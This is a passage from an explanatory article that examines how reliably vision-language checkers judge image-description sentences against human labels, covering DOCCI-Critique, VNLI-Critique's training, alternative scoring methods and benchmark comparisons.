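| InstructBLIP | 4.0 | 61.3 | 170 |
| PaLI-5B | 10.9 | 68.0 | 360 |
| VILA | 8.6 | 78.1 | 180 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 2.0 | 80.4 | 35 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 6.4 | 81.8 | 115 |
| Molmo | 6.6 | 82.7 | 110 |
| LLaVA-OneVision Chat | 9.5 | 85.7 | 125 |
| Qwen2-VL | 9.8 | 87.6 | 125 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.0 | 95.1 | 60 |
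| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.8 | 96.1 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 97.1 | 20 |

The captioners' sentences were correct 76.5% of the time on average, with every captioner weighted equally. The share is about 80% when all sentences are pooled, because the more accurate captioners tended to write more.

About 60% of the roughly 2,000 rejected sentences came from the five least accurate captioners, and only about 6% came from GPT-4o and the two Gemini models. A checker's score on DOCCI-Critique therefore mostly reflects how well it finds the mistakes of weak captioners. Current captioners probably make mistakes more like GPT-4o's, but the dataset has only about 20 of those, too few to measure precisely how well a checker finds them. The labels also can't reliably distinguish the best captioners from one another. GPT-4o wrote about 620 sentences, so changing six labels would move its score by a point, which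 is the gap between it and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The agreement figure from the PaliGemma 2 study probably applies roughly to the DOCCI-Critique labels too. Five captioners' descriptions have the same average length in both papers, so they may well be the same texts. For four of the five, the error rates also match to within a percentage point. The fifth, VILA, has an error rate of 28.6% in the PaliGemma 2 paper and about 21% in DOCCI-Critique, which is a large difference if the texts are the same.

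### A vote on the racing-car mural

The description of the red car and the mural shows how a majority vote works and how it can fail. Annotators had to give a rationale for every vote of neutral or contradiction, so the number of rationales shows how many of them rejected each sentence. In the table, the other annotators are assumed to have chosen entailment.

| Claim in the sentence | Rationales | Implied vote | Label |
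|---|---|---|---|
| There is a large mural or poster behind the car | 0 | 5–0 for | Correct |
| The mural shows a red Formula 1 car with the number 16 on its side | 2 | 3–2 for | Correct |
| The mural's background has a track, the colors of the French flag and a checkered flag | 3 | 3–2 against | Incorrect |

The second sentence passes, although the number is actually on the front of the car. The two annotators who rejected it independently gave the same specific reason, so the other three probably missed the detail. If a checker correctly flagged this sentence, the benchmark would count it as a false alarm. The third sentence fails by one vote. All three annotators who rejected it noted that there was no checkered flag, and one added that the blue, white and red were there.

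Majority voting works well for errors that most annotators notice. Suppose each of five annotators independently notices an error with probability *q*. The chance that at least three notice it is 94% if *q* is 0.8, but only 32% if *q* is 0.4. For small details, a majority vote can therefore catch fewer errors than a single annotator would.

A stricter rule that rejected a sentence if any annotator objected would catch 92% of the errors with *q* = 0.4. But if each annotator also wrongly objected to 3% of correct sentences, the rule would reject 14% of correct sentences. It might be better to review the split votes and read the rationales, which DOCCI-Critique makes possible.

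Some split votes have causes other than oversight. The sentence about flamingos standing in water also has two rationales, both objecting to its mention of trees, which implies another 3–2 vote in its favor. The annotators may all have seen the same distant foliage and disagreed about whether to call it trees.

### What the merged label hides

Merging neutral with contradiction loses information about what kind of mistake a captioner made. For example, one sentence describes a stuffed toy pig as having black hooves on its front and back feet. An annotator wrote that the back hooves are pink and the front ones aren't visible, so the photograph contradicts half of the claim and can't confirm or rule out the other half. The annotator chose contradiction, but the final label would also have been "not factual" if they had chosen neutral.

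The difference matters for correcting the sentence, because an editor can change the back hooves from black to pink but can only delete the claim about the front hooves, or guess. It also matters for comparing captioners. Suppose two captioners each produce 20% non-entailed sentences, one because it gets colors and positions wrong and the other because it guesses people's jobs and relationships. They get the same score, although the first needs better vision and the second needs to guess less.

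Merging labels can also create a majority. If two annotators choose entailment, two choose neutral and one chooses contradiction, no label has a majority, but the sentence fails by three votes to two once neutral and contradiction are merged.

The case for merging is still good. A reader who can't see the image has no use for an unsupported claim, whether it is false or just unverifiable. People also disagree about which of the two labels applies, so some of the information lost by merging would have been unreliable. The best solution is to score with the merged label and publish the original votes alongside it.

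### When people see the same image differently

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people agree more about a photograph than about its caption, as one might expect since the photograph leaves less to imagine. The test used 225 pairs from the original text dataset, all initially labelled neutral, chosen so that their corrected visual labels were evenly divided between entailment, neutral and contradiction.

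Five people judged each hypothesis twice, first against the caption and later against the photograph. Each time they chose a label, wrote a short explanation and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In total, 21 people, most of them master's students in computer science, made 2,250 annotations. Because the same five people judged both versions of a hypothesis, a change in the votes can't be due to a change of annotators.

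| Votes for the three labels | Pairs, with caption | Pairs, with photograph | Mean confidence, with photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0–0 | 105 | 92 | 5.41 |
| 4–1–0 | 68 | 68 | 5.00 |
| 3–2–0 | 39 | 46 | 4.76 |
| 3–1–1 | 9 | 11 | 4.69 |
| 2–2–1 | 4 | 8 | 4.62 |

The photographs didn't reduce disagreement overall. Riedler and colleagues measured it with entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of votes for each label. Entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.97 for a 3–2 split and 1.52 for a 2–2–1 split. Average entropy was 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photographs, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.15. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85.

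Their examples help explain why. With the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog," all five annotators chose neutral for the claim that a hunter is posing with his dog. With the photograph, one chose entailment because the man is hunting, two chose contradiction because he is shooting and not posing, and two stayed with neutral. The photograph gave them more to consider, and they focused on different parts of it. With neutral and contradiction merged into one label, the vote would be 4–1 against the sentence, although those four disagree about whether it is false.

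Some of this disagreement is legitimate. When the claim was that a dog playing with a football is happy, three people chose neutral and two chose entailment, and each gave the same label for the caption and the photograph. They differed in how much evidence they wanted before attributing an emotion to an animal, and looking more closely at the photograph wouldn't settle that. Do and colleagues had found the same problem earlier, when three of them labeled 100 random pairs and all agreed on only 54. They traced the ambiguity mainly to emotions, matters of taste, and vague terms such as "crowded."

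Other cases have a right answer. Annotators disagreed about whether two snarling dogs were pitbulls because some knew more about dog breeds than others. One annotator labeled the claim that a scene was in Colorado a contradiction because there was "no evidence" for it, but under the study's definitions, a claim without evidence is neutral. The label is a mistake, or at least reflects a different idea of what contradiction means.

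Vote counts alone can't separate these cases, and confidence ratings don't help much. People were less confident when they disagreed, but even in 3–2 splits over photographs the average was 4.76 out of 6. The written explanations are more useful, and they also show that an annotator can give the same label twice for different reasons. One annotator rejected a claim about a girl both times, first because the caption said she was playing, not learning, and then because her parents weren't in the photograph.

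These pairs are much harder than typical sentences from a description because Riedler and colleagues selected them from the least stable class. Annotators should disagree less about a sentence that gives the color of a car, so the disagreement in this study is probably close to a worst case. The vote counts give a rough human standard for such hard cases. An average annotator chose the majority label for a photograph about 83% of the time, excluding the eight pairs with no majority. This figure is slightly too high because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority.

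The new majority labels also differ from the corrected e-SNLI-VE labels for about a quarter of the 225 pairs, so even corrected labels are far from settled for sentences like these. But disagreement among people doesn't fully explain why models do badly on these sentences. The best of the 13 open models that Riedler and colleagues tested matched the majority label 61.8% of the time, much less often than the average annotator did.

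## How a model is made to judge a sentence against an image

Researchers can use human labels to train a checker as well as to test one. To make VNLI-Critique, Gordon and colleagues started with PaliGemma 2 10B, a model by Steiner and colleagues, and trained it further on descriptions that people had checked sentence by sentence, with labels like those in DOCCI-Critique.

### From photograph to tokens

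PaliGemma 2 10B has 9.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most belong to its language model, Gemma 2 9B. Its image encoder, SigLIP-So400m, is far smaller.

The version in VNLI-Critique first resizes every photograph to 448 × 448 pixels. The encoder divides it into a 32 × 32 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and produces one vector per patch. Multiplying these vectors by a learned matrix converts them to the format Gemma 2 uses for words. The resulting 1,024 image tokens go in front of the text, and the language model continues the sequence with its answer.

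The language model can draw on different patches for different words, whereas CLIPScore has only one vector for the whole photograph.

Small details can still get lost. A number that takes up 2% of a photograph's width is only nine pixels wide after resizing, less than one patch. Steiner and colleagues compared the 10B model at 224 and 448 pixels after training it for various tasks. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 76.6% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, but only from 84.0% to 85.3% on a counting test. A sharper image would therefore probably help a checker more with reading signs and labels than with counting flamingos. PaliGemma 2 also comes in an 896-pixel version with 4,096 image tokens, but each training example takes about 3.7 times as much compute.

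The original model had already learned to write captions, read text, answer questions and locate objects, but before the extra training, its scores for the sentences in DOCCI-Critique were close to chance.

### Where the training sentences came from

To get the examples of realistic mistakes that a checker needs, Gordon and colleagues used more than 70 variants of PaliGemma 2 to write paragraph-long image descriptions. Each variant was trained on the human-written descriptions in DOCCI with different settings. People then labeled the sentences using the DOCCI-Critique protocol, and the majority vote became the training label.

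Gordon and colleagues do not report what share of the sentences were false, but it was probably at least a fifth. Annotators rejected about a fifth of the sentences from the 10B model that Steiner and colleagues trained on DOCCI, and 28.4% of those from the 3B version.

For each false sentence, the model was trained to write the longest rationale as its critique. Length is a crude guide to quality. For the claim that there were eight flamingos, the longest rationale in DOCCI-Critique is "The count of eight flamingos is incorrect; I can see at least ten," but a shorter one gives the correct number, eleven, which would be more useful to an editor. Gordon and colleagues suggest combining the rationales in future.

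Using one family of models to write all the descriptions also has a drawback, because the captioners and the checker use the same type of image encoder and probably miss some of the same details. If a person labels a sentence about a tiny sign as false, but the sign is illegible at 448 pixels, the checker can't learn to read it. It might instead learn that sentences about tiny signs are often false. That would help on average, but the verdict would no longer depend on the photograph.

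### Did the checker train on its own test?

Gordon and colleagues give conflicting accounts of VNLI-Critique's training data. They call the data "distinct from DOCCI-Critique" when describing how they built the model, but in their discussion of limitations they say the model was "trained for factuality classification on DOCCI-Critique." Their project page repeats the abstract and doesn't resolve the contradiction.

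The first account is more likely to be right, because it includes details of the captioners, the labels and the critiques. The second may loosely describe data that people labeled the same way. If the second were literally true, the model's results on DOCCI-Critique would partly measure memory, though its results on other datasets would be unaffected.

VNLI-Critique's training and test data might share photographs even if they don't share descriptions. DOCCI-Critique uses the 100 photographs in "qual-dev," a part of DOCCI. Steiner and colleagues had their DOCCI-trained variants describe the same photographs, and people then rated the sentences. Those ratings would have been convenient training data for VNLI-Critique, but it is unknown whether Gordon and colleagues used them. If they did, the checker could have learned from one description that a photograph contains eleven flamingos and used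 this to judge another description of the same photograph. Until someone clarifies this, results on other datasets are better evidence of how the checker handles new photographs.

### Two prompts for one model

VNLI-Critique performs two tasks, each with its own prompt. The first prompt gives the model the image and the earlier part of the description, and the model must answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the next piece of text fits the image. The second prompt gives it the same material, along with a statement that the text is inaccurate, and the model must explain what is wrong.

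In both prompts, one pair of tags encloses the earlier text, called the prefix, and another pair encloses the sentence to judge. For the street scene with the motorcycle, the inputs for the first three sentences would be:

| Sentence to judge | Prefix |
|---|---|
| A person rides a motorcycle down a city street. | (empty) |
| The motorcycle is parked at the roadside while its rider does a wheelie. | Sentence 1 |
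| A cable car is traveling along the street. | Sentences 1 and 2 |

The prefix contains only what comes before the sentence, but the human annotators could read the whole description. If a later sentence explains an unclear phrase, the annotators have information that the checker lacks.

The second prompt assumes the sentence is wrong. If the sentence is true, the model is therefore likely to invent a fault, and the prompt gives it no way to withdraw the verdict. The verdict also comes before the critique and doesn't depend on it, so the model could answer "No" because of one detail and then criticize another.

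### A cheap training run

Gordon and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters over five epochs (passes through the training data), in batches of 128 examples. They kept the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, at 0.000001. This low rate is in line with Steiner and colleagues' finding that larger PaliGemma 2 models tend to do best with lower rates. Dropout of 0.1, which randomly switches off a tenth of the affected connections at each step, helped prevent the model from memorizing its examples.

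The run took about an hour and a half on 128 of Google's TPUv5e chips. At $1.20 per chip-hour, it cost about $230.

That figure excludes the original PaliGemma 2, the 70 captioners and the human labels. The labels may well have cost more than the run. If an annotator needs 30 seconds per sentence and earns $20 an hour, the rate for DOCCI-Critique, five annotators cost about 83 cents per sentence, so $230 would pay for fewer than 300 sentences. Someone who already has labels can retrain a checker cheaply, but adapting one to a new type of image would require new labels.

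### From "Yes" or "No" to a score

A language model assigns a raw score to every token that could come next. If *a* is the raw score for "Yes" and *b* is the raw score for "No," a function called softmax converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾).

Only the difference between *a* and *b* matters. The table uses invented raw scores for the same three sentences.

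| Sentence | *a* ("Yes") | *b* ("No") | *p* | Verdict with cut-off 0.5 | Verdict with cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riding down the street | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | correct | correct |
| Parked at the roadside | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.18 | incorrect | incorrect |
| Cable car | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.73 | correct | incorrect |

VNLI-Critique chooses whichever answer has the higher score, which amounts to a cut-off of 0.5. This treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If *p* is the true probability that a sentence is correct, keeping the sentence has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *M*, where *M* is the loss from a missed error. Flagging it has an expected loss of *p* × *F*, where *F* is the loss from a false alarm. Flagging is better when *p* is below *M*/(*M* + *F*). If a missed error is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off should be 0.8.

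The score *p* may not be the true probability, especially for a captioner that makes fewer mistakes than those in the training data. Suppose a quarter of the training sentences were false and *p* was accurate for them. The odds that a random training sentence was correct would be 3 to 1. For GPT-5's descriptions, where 6.5% of sentences are false, the odds are about 14 to 1. If the checker were equally good at recognizing errors in both sets, a GPT-5 sentence with a *p* of 0.5 would be correct about 83% of the time. Many of the sentences flagged with a cut-off of 0.5 would therefore be false alarms. A small set of labeled sentences from the new captioner would help in choosing a better cut-off.

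Gordon and colleagues leave two parts of their calculation unclear. They apply softmax to "confidence scores," which could be either raw scores or probabilities. If they are probabilities, a model that gave "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1 would produce a score of only 0.69, and no sentence could score above 0.73. The ranking of sentences and the verdicts at 0.5 would stay the same, but a cut-off of 0.8 would flag every sentence, so anyone reusing the method should check the range of scores before choosing a cut-off. They also mention a "5-sample strategy" for deriving scores, at least for the other models in their comparison, but don't explain it.

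### Other ways to get a verdict

Researchers have several alternatives to training a yes-or-no checker. They differ mainly in what the judging model receives as input and what else they require.

| Method | Input to the judging model | Result | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained yes-or-no checker | Image, earlier text, sentence | Probability of "Yes" relative to "No" | Many human-labeled sentences |
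| Rating | Caption with the image or a reference caption | Number from 0 to 100 | A strong general model |
| Generated questions | Image and questions about the text | Share of answers that match the text | A model to write questions and one to answer them |
| Single question | Image and text | Probability of "Yes" | Access to the model's probabilities |
| Text inference | Trusted description and one claim | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | A detailed description of every image |
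| True or false | Image and one claim | Difference between two probabilities | Claim extraction and access to probabilities |

### Asking for a rating

The simplest method to set up is to ask a general model for a score. CLAIR, whose prompt Jain and colleagues reproduce, gives a language model a candidate caption and a human reference caption, but not the image. The model rates from 0 to 100 how likely the two captions are to describe the same image, and gives a reason. FLEUR uses the image instead of a reference caption, as Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) explain in *BEiTScore*.

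CLAIR's question is a poor test of a single detail. A description that puts the number 16 on the wrong part of a racing car is still obviously about the same photograph, so it can deserve a high rating. The prompt also doesn't set a passing score, so users need some labeled sentences to decide whether a sentence with 85 points should pass.

### Asking questions about the text

TIFA, a metric designed for text-to-image systems, uses one model to write questions and expected answers from the text and another to answer the questions from the image. The score is the share of answers that match. The sentence about the mural might produce four questions: what kind of car the mural shows, what color the car is, what number it has, and where the number is. If only the last answer differs from the text, the score is 0.75 and the mismatch identifies the error.

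Checking a description by having a model answer questions about the image fails if no question covers the false detail or if the model can't see it. Evidence from smaller models suggests that the second problem can happen often. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) generated questions from detailed image descriptions and had three small vision-language models answer each one repeatedly. It classed a question as unknown to a model if more than 20% of the model's answers were wrong. For human-written DOCCI descriptions, the three models averaged between 5.5 and 6.3 unknown questions per description. In a separate sample of 1,000 DOCCI images, the method produced about 12 questions per image, so each model was unreliable on roughly half. These models are old and small, and current ones should do better, but a wrong answer still looks the same as an error in the description.

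VQAScore needs only one question. It asks a visual question-answering model "Does this figure show…?" with the text inserted, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score:

VQAScore = *P*("Yes" | image, question).

This is close to what VNLI-Critique does. However, the standard question doesn't include the earlier sentences, and the underlying model wasn't trained on labeled errors in long descriptions.

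### Comparing the text with a trusted description

A model can check a description without the image if someone has already described the image well. Yanuka and colleagues call their version of this method Decomposed NLI. It uses Gemini, a general model from Google, to split a generated description into atomic propositions and compare each with a human-written description of the same image. In one example, Gemini labels as a contradiction the claim that at least four ducks are visible.

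To test the method, three people judged each of 2,812 propositions against the images. Yanuka and colleagues measured how closely the two sets of labels matched with the phi coefficient. For two labels,

φ = (*n*₁₁*n*₀₀ − *n*₁₀*n*₀₁) / √(*r*₁*r*₀*c*₁*c*₀),

where *n*₁₁ and *n*₀₀ count the propositions on which the method and the people agree, *n*₁₀ and *n*₀₁ count the two types of disagreement, and *r* and *c* are the row and column totals. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no association. Phi was 0.73 with DOCCI's original human descriptions and 0.67 with descriptions by Gemini. If both sets of labels were evenly split between true and false, these values would correspond to agreement on about 87% and 84% of propositions.

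The main weakness is that the text leaves out things the photograph shows, which also made many of SNLI-VE's neutral labels wrong. A neutral claim could be true, false or a matter of taste, so Yanuka and colleagues discard neutral labels. A captioner can therefore invent details that the trusted description doesn't cover without adding to its count of contradictions.

A good correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate error rates. For two captioners trained on synthetic descriptions, PaliGemma and TinyLLaVA, the text-only method found contradictions in 38.9% and 38.1% of propositions, while people looking at the images found them in 19% and 52%. The human sample was much smaller, at only 20 images per captioner, but the results differ so much that the text-only figures aren't a safe basis for comparing the two captioners.

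Whether the judging model does better with the image or a text description of it depends partly on the subject. In *Symbal*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that recur across a dataset, such as X-ray reports that diagnose an enlarged heart whenever a pacemaker is visible. They planted such errors in 420 datasets. For everyday photographs, their system's top five guesses included the planted false statement in 94.2% of datasets when the judging model received the image, and in 85.0% when the same model received a machine-written caption instead.

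For chest X-rays, their best setup for finding the false statement used text alone. It succeeded in 75.0% of datasets without reference reports and 95.0% with them. Finding a recurring error is easier than judging a single sentence, because mistakes on individual sentences can average out. Still, the results suggest that a trusted text is most useful when the judging model interprets the image poorly. In their evaluation, Jain and colleagues give the judge both the photograph and a detailed human description.

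### True or false, one claim at a time

CapMAS, the captioning system with the slow process of extracting and checking propositions, gives a vision-language model the image and the prompt "True or False?" followed by one proposition. The method comes from Lee and colleagues (2025). Jain and colleagues, who use CapMAS as a comparison for their own captioner, set out its formula in their appendix:

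*h* = −log(max(*p*_true − *p*_false, ε)).

Here *p*_true and *p*_false are the probabilities that the model's first token is "True" or "False," and ε is a small positive number that keeps the logarithm's argument positive. A high *h* indicates a likely hallucination, and CapMAS keeps a proposition only if *h* is below a threshold. With natural logarithms, *p*_true = 0.90 and *p*_false = 0.05 give *h* = −log(0.85) ≈ 0.16, while 0.60 and 0.30 give *h* ≈ 1.20. With a threshold of 1, CapMAS would keep the first proposition and reject the second, although "True" was the more likely token for both.

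The CapMAS formula differs from softmax when the model gives both answers a low probability. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.03 and "False" 0.01, with the rest going to other tokens. A softmax over the two answers gives "True" 0.75, which looks fairly confident. The CapMAS difference is only 0.02, so *h* is 3.9 and the proposition fails. This is safer with a general model, which may not tend to answer in one word. But every proposition for which "False" is at least as likely as "True" gets the same *h*, so the score can't rank the worst claims.

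General models may also accept too many false propositions. Jain and colleagues cite research in which language-model judges accepted about 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If a description had 75 true and 25 false propositions, such a judge would accept 72 of the true ones and about 19 of the false ones, so the description would appear 91% accurate instead of 75%. A majority vote among several judges did not remove the bias. Using probabilities instead of plain verdicts can partly correct it, because a stricter threshold will catch more false propositions if they tend to get lower probabilities of "True" than true ones.

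### A smaller scorer from 2026

All of these methods can be slow with a large model. Gomes and colleagues trained a much smaller one, BEiTScore, to rate captions without a reference. Its two versions have 222 million and 675 million parameters. The model processes the image and text together and produces a single number *x*, which a sigmoid converts into a score, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). VNLI-Critique uses the same formula, with *a* − *b* in place of *x*.

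BEiTScore's training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to tell true captions from false ones. A language model made many of the false captions by changing objects, attributes, actions, counts or positions, or by swapping who does what to whom. Other false captions had shuffled or repeated words, or belonged to similar images. In the second stage, the model learned to predict human ratings of captions. Gomes and colleagues report that BEiTScore is 20 to 60 times smaller than metrics based on large language models and runs 30 to 100 times faster.

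BEiTScore rates whole captions rather than individual sentences, and its human ratings provide little training in spotting small errors. Skipping the first stage barely changed how well the scores matched human ratings. Gomes and colleagues attribute this to the tests, which use short captions and emphasize overall fit. To turn BEiTScore into a sentence checker, researchers could replace the second-stage ratings with true-or-false labels for individual sentences and supply the earlier text as VNLI-Critique does. The small model might then screen sentences quickly and leave the doubtful ones to a larger checker.

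## Agreement with human labels, on single sentences and in rankings

Gordon and colleagues compared VNLI-Critique's verdicts on single sentences with human labels, and its ranking of the 14 captioners with the ranking based on those labels. It did very well in both tests on their own benchmark, DOCCI-Critique. When they repeated the sentence test on two other datasets, general models not trained for the task did about as well or better.

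### Verdicts on single sentences

The other two datasets are M-HalDetect, which contains InstructBLIP's descriptions of everyday photographs, and CHOCOLATE, which contains descriptions of charts. In the table, each cell shows macro-F1 and then AUROC. A dash means no published figure.

| Checker | DOCCI-Critique | M-HalDetect | CHOCOLATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNLI-Critique | 0.83 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
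| GPT-4o, answering yes or no | 0.74 / – | 0.69 / – | 0.70 / – |
| GPT-4o, with VQAScore | – / 0.88 | – / 0.85 | – / 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.36 / 0.65 | 0.75 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.81 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.44 / 0.75 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.65 / 0.73 | 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.54 / 0.68 |
| PaliGemma 2, before the extra training | 0.23 / 0.51 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.00 / 0.53 |

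The last row shows how much training helped. The untrained model's macro-F1 of 0.00 means that none of its verdicts were right, which would be unlikely even with guessing. It probably didn't give usable yes-or-no answers about charts.

On DOCCI-Critique, VNLI-Critique leads the next-best models by 0.09 in macro-F1 and 0.05 in AUROC. Gordon and colleagues don't report its precision or recall, but both can be estimated from their other figures. When each captioner is weighted by its number of sentences, people rejected about 20% of all sentences and VNLI-Critique flagged about 21%. Together with its macro-F1 of 0.83, these rates imply that it caught roughly three-quarters of the false sentences and flagged about 7% of the true ones, and that about 72% of its flags were right.

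On M-HalDetect, the lead over Qwen2.5-VL-7B is only 0.01 in macro-F1. The unrounded difference could be anything from almost nothing to almost 0.02, and no confidence intervals are given. The lead over GPT-4o with VQAScore is also 0.01, in AUROC. Gordon and colleagues call the result state of the art, but their comparison leaves out the checker that Gunjal and colleagues trained on M-HalDetect. That checker had an F1 score of 78.4% on sentences, though Gunjal and colleagues may have averaged the classes differently.

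Newer general models also do about as well as VNLI-Critique on M-HalDetect. Saito and colleagues report an AUROC of 85.4 for GPT-5-mini and 83.0 for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 86 for VNLI-Critique. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Saito and colleagues showed the models each sentence without the rest of the description and asked for a score from 0 to 100. Still, there is little reason to expect VNLI-Critique to beat a current general model at checking descriptions of everyday photographs.

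Some of the low macro-F1 scores reflect a poor cut-off more than a poor ability to recognize errors. LLaVA-OneVision has a higher AUROC than mPLUG-Owl3 on all three datasets but a lower macro-F1, because it accepts too many sentences. In DOCCI-Critique, it accepted between 83% and 100% of the sentences from each of the 14 captioners. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected too many there, accepting only 16% of GPT-4o's sentences, while people accepted 97%. Better cut-offs would probably help both models, whereas VNLI-Critique had already learned its cut-off from human labels.

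The AUROC figures have a weakness too. If a general model's score is the share of "Yes" answers among its five samples, the score can take only six values, and many true and false sentences will tie. This may be why Gemini 2.0 Flash has a modest AUROC on DOCCI-Critique but the joint second-best macro-F1.

### Descriptions of charts

In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built CHOCOLATE, a dataset of chart captions from six systems, including GPT-4V and Google's Bard. Of its 5,323 sentences, 2,762 (52%) are false. Annotators marked the type of each error. For a chart of voter turnout in US midterm elections, a wrong percentage is a value error, naming the wrong group as having the highest turnout is a label error, and calling a falling line rising is a trend error. A sentence about Vietnamese voters is an out-of-context error, because the chart has no separate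 figures for them.

The labels are fairly reliable. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.63. With classes this evenly split, that corresponds to two annotators agreeing on about 82% of sentences.

VNLI-Critique's macro-F1 of 0.68 means that roughly 70% of its verdicts on these sentences were right. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o all scored higher, and four of the other methods had a higher AUROC. Gordon and colleagues call the result highly competitive. It is respectable for a checker whose extra training used descriptions of photographs, but the general models are a better choice for checking chart descriptions.

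Charts probably demand a different skill, since judging a claim about a percentage often means reading a bar's height from an axis. GPT-4V had trouble with this when it wrote the descriptions. Its sentences were false 18% of the time on charts from the Pew Research Center and 37% of the time on charts from another collection, VisText. Most of the Pew charts print the values next to the bars or lines, which Huang and colleagues suggest explains the difference. In a small demonstration, GPT-4V described a chart more accurately when its bars had labels.

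Shrinking every chart to 448 × 448 pixels may also hurt VNLI-Critique, since Steiner and colleagues found that chart tasks benefited mainly from higher image resolution. Nobody has tested whether a higher-resolution version of VNLI-Critique would do better on CHOCOLATE.

### How much of the lead is a home advantage

VNLI-Critique leads the best general models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, by 0.09 in macro-F1 on DOCCI-Critique. On M-HalDetect, its lead is 0.02 over Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.07 over GPT-4o. If the two general models' scores reflect how difficult each dataset is, being tested on its home dataset, DOCCI-Critique, raised VNLI-Critique's macro-F1 by between 0.02 and 0.07. This is a crude estimate, since macro-F1 also depends on the share of false sentences and on each model's cut-off.

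The advantage may come partly from the checker's training labels, which followed the benchmark's own rules about what counts as an error. The training images may also resemble the benchmark's, if they too came from DOCCI. According to *DOCCI*, the paper that introduced the collection, a single researcher took all of its roughly 15,000 photographs, so even photographs a model has never seen may share places, objects and composition with ones it has.

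Some of the errors are similar too. PaLI-5B wrote about 360 of the 2,000 false sentences in DOCCI-Critique, more than any other captioner. Steiner and colleagues evaluated a version of PaLI-5B trained on DOCCI and found that 32.9% of its sentences were false, almost exactly PaLI-5B's share in DOCCI-Critique. If it is the same model, the captioner with the most errors in the test set learned from the same human descriptions as the captioners that wrote the training data.

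Learning the annotation rules is a legitimate advantage, and another team could gain it by labeling some sentences under its own rules. Familiarity with one person's photographs would not help with other images. Researchers could separate the two effects by applying the DOCCI-Critique protocol to photographs from another source.

### The same checker on a better captioner

A checker's flags are less often correct when the captioner makes fewer mistakes, even if the checker's skill stays the same. Suppose a checker catches 80% of false sentences and flags 10% of true ones. The table shows what happens with 2,000 sentences at two error rates: 23.5%, the average for the captioners in DOCCI-Critique, and 6.5%, the rate Saito and colleagues found for GPT-5.

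| | 23.5% false | 6.5% false |
|---|---|---|
| False sentences | 470 | 130 |
| False sentences flagged | 376 | 104 |
| True sentences | 1,530 | 1,870 |
| True sentences flagged | 153 | 187 |
| Share of flags that are right | 71% | 36% |
| False sentences among those not flagged | 6.4% | 1.5% |

Most flags are right with the weaker captioners, but nearly two out of three are false alarms with GPT-5, because there are many more true sentences to flag by mistake. To bring the share of correct flags back to 71%, the checker would have to reduce its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 2.3% while still catching 80% of the errors.

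Macro-F1 would show this problem, but AUROC would not, since it doesn't depend on how many sentences are false. The invented checker's Macro-F1 is 0.84 in the first column, almost the same as VNLI-Critique's on DOCCI-Critique, and 0.72 in the second.

The second column may also be too optimistic, because Saito and colleagues found that stronger captioners' errors are harder to catch. If the checker caught only 40% of GPT-5's errors instead of 80%, just 22% of its flags would be right.

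People rejected about 3% of GPT-4o's sentences, while VNLI-Critique flagged about 5%. Even if it flagged every sentence that people rejected, only about 60% of its flags could be right.

How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged sentences. Deleting them does little harm when there are plenty of others, and it lowers the share of false sentences in the remaining text from 6.5% to 1.5%. Rewriting them automatically is riskier, because most of them are already true.

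### Ranking fourteen captioners

For the ranking test, Gordon and colleagues used each checker to judge every sentence in DOCCI-Critique, then ranked the captioners in three ways: by the share of descriptions in which every sentence is correct, by the share of correct sentences among all that a captioner wrote, and by the average share of correct sentences per description. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each checker's rankings and the human ones.

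| Checker | Wholly correct descriptions | Correct sentences overall | Correct sentences per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNLI-Critique | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.968 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.956 |
| GPT-4o | 0.920 | 0.975 | 0.987 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.889 | 0.855 | 0.851 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.734 | 0.741 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.290 | 0.692 | 0.697 |
| Emu3-Chat | −0.192 | 0.059 | 0.007 |

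VNLI-Critique comes first on two criteria, and GPT-4o beats it on the third. Most of the differences among the top three are tiny. Swapping two neighbors in the ranking of 14 captioners changes Spearman's ρ by about 0.004, and the three scores for correct sentences overall differ by no more than one such swap. The only score that clearly stands apart is GPT-4o's 0.920 for wholly correct descriptions.

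On the third criterion, VNLI-Critique put 86 of the 91 pairs of captioners in the same order as people did, reversed four and tied one. Three of the reversals involve Molmo, which people ranked sixth and VNLI-Critique ranked ninth. In each reversed pair, the two captioners' human scores were within about five percentage points of each other.

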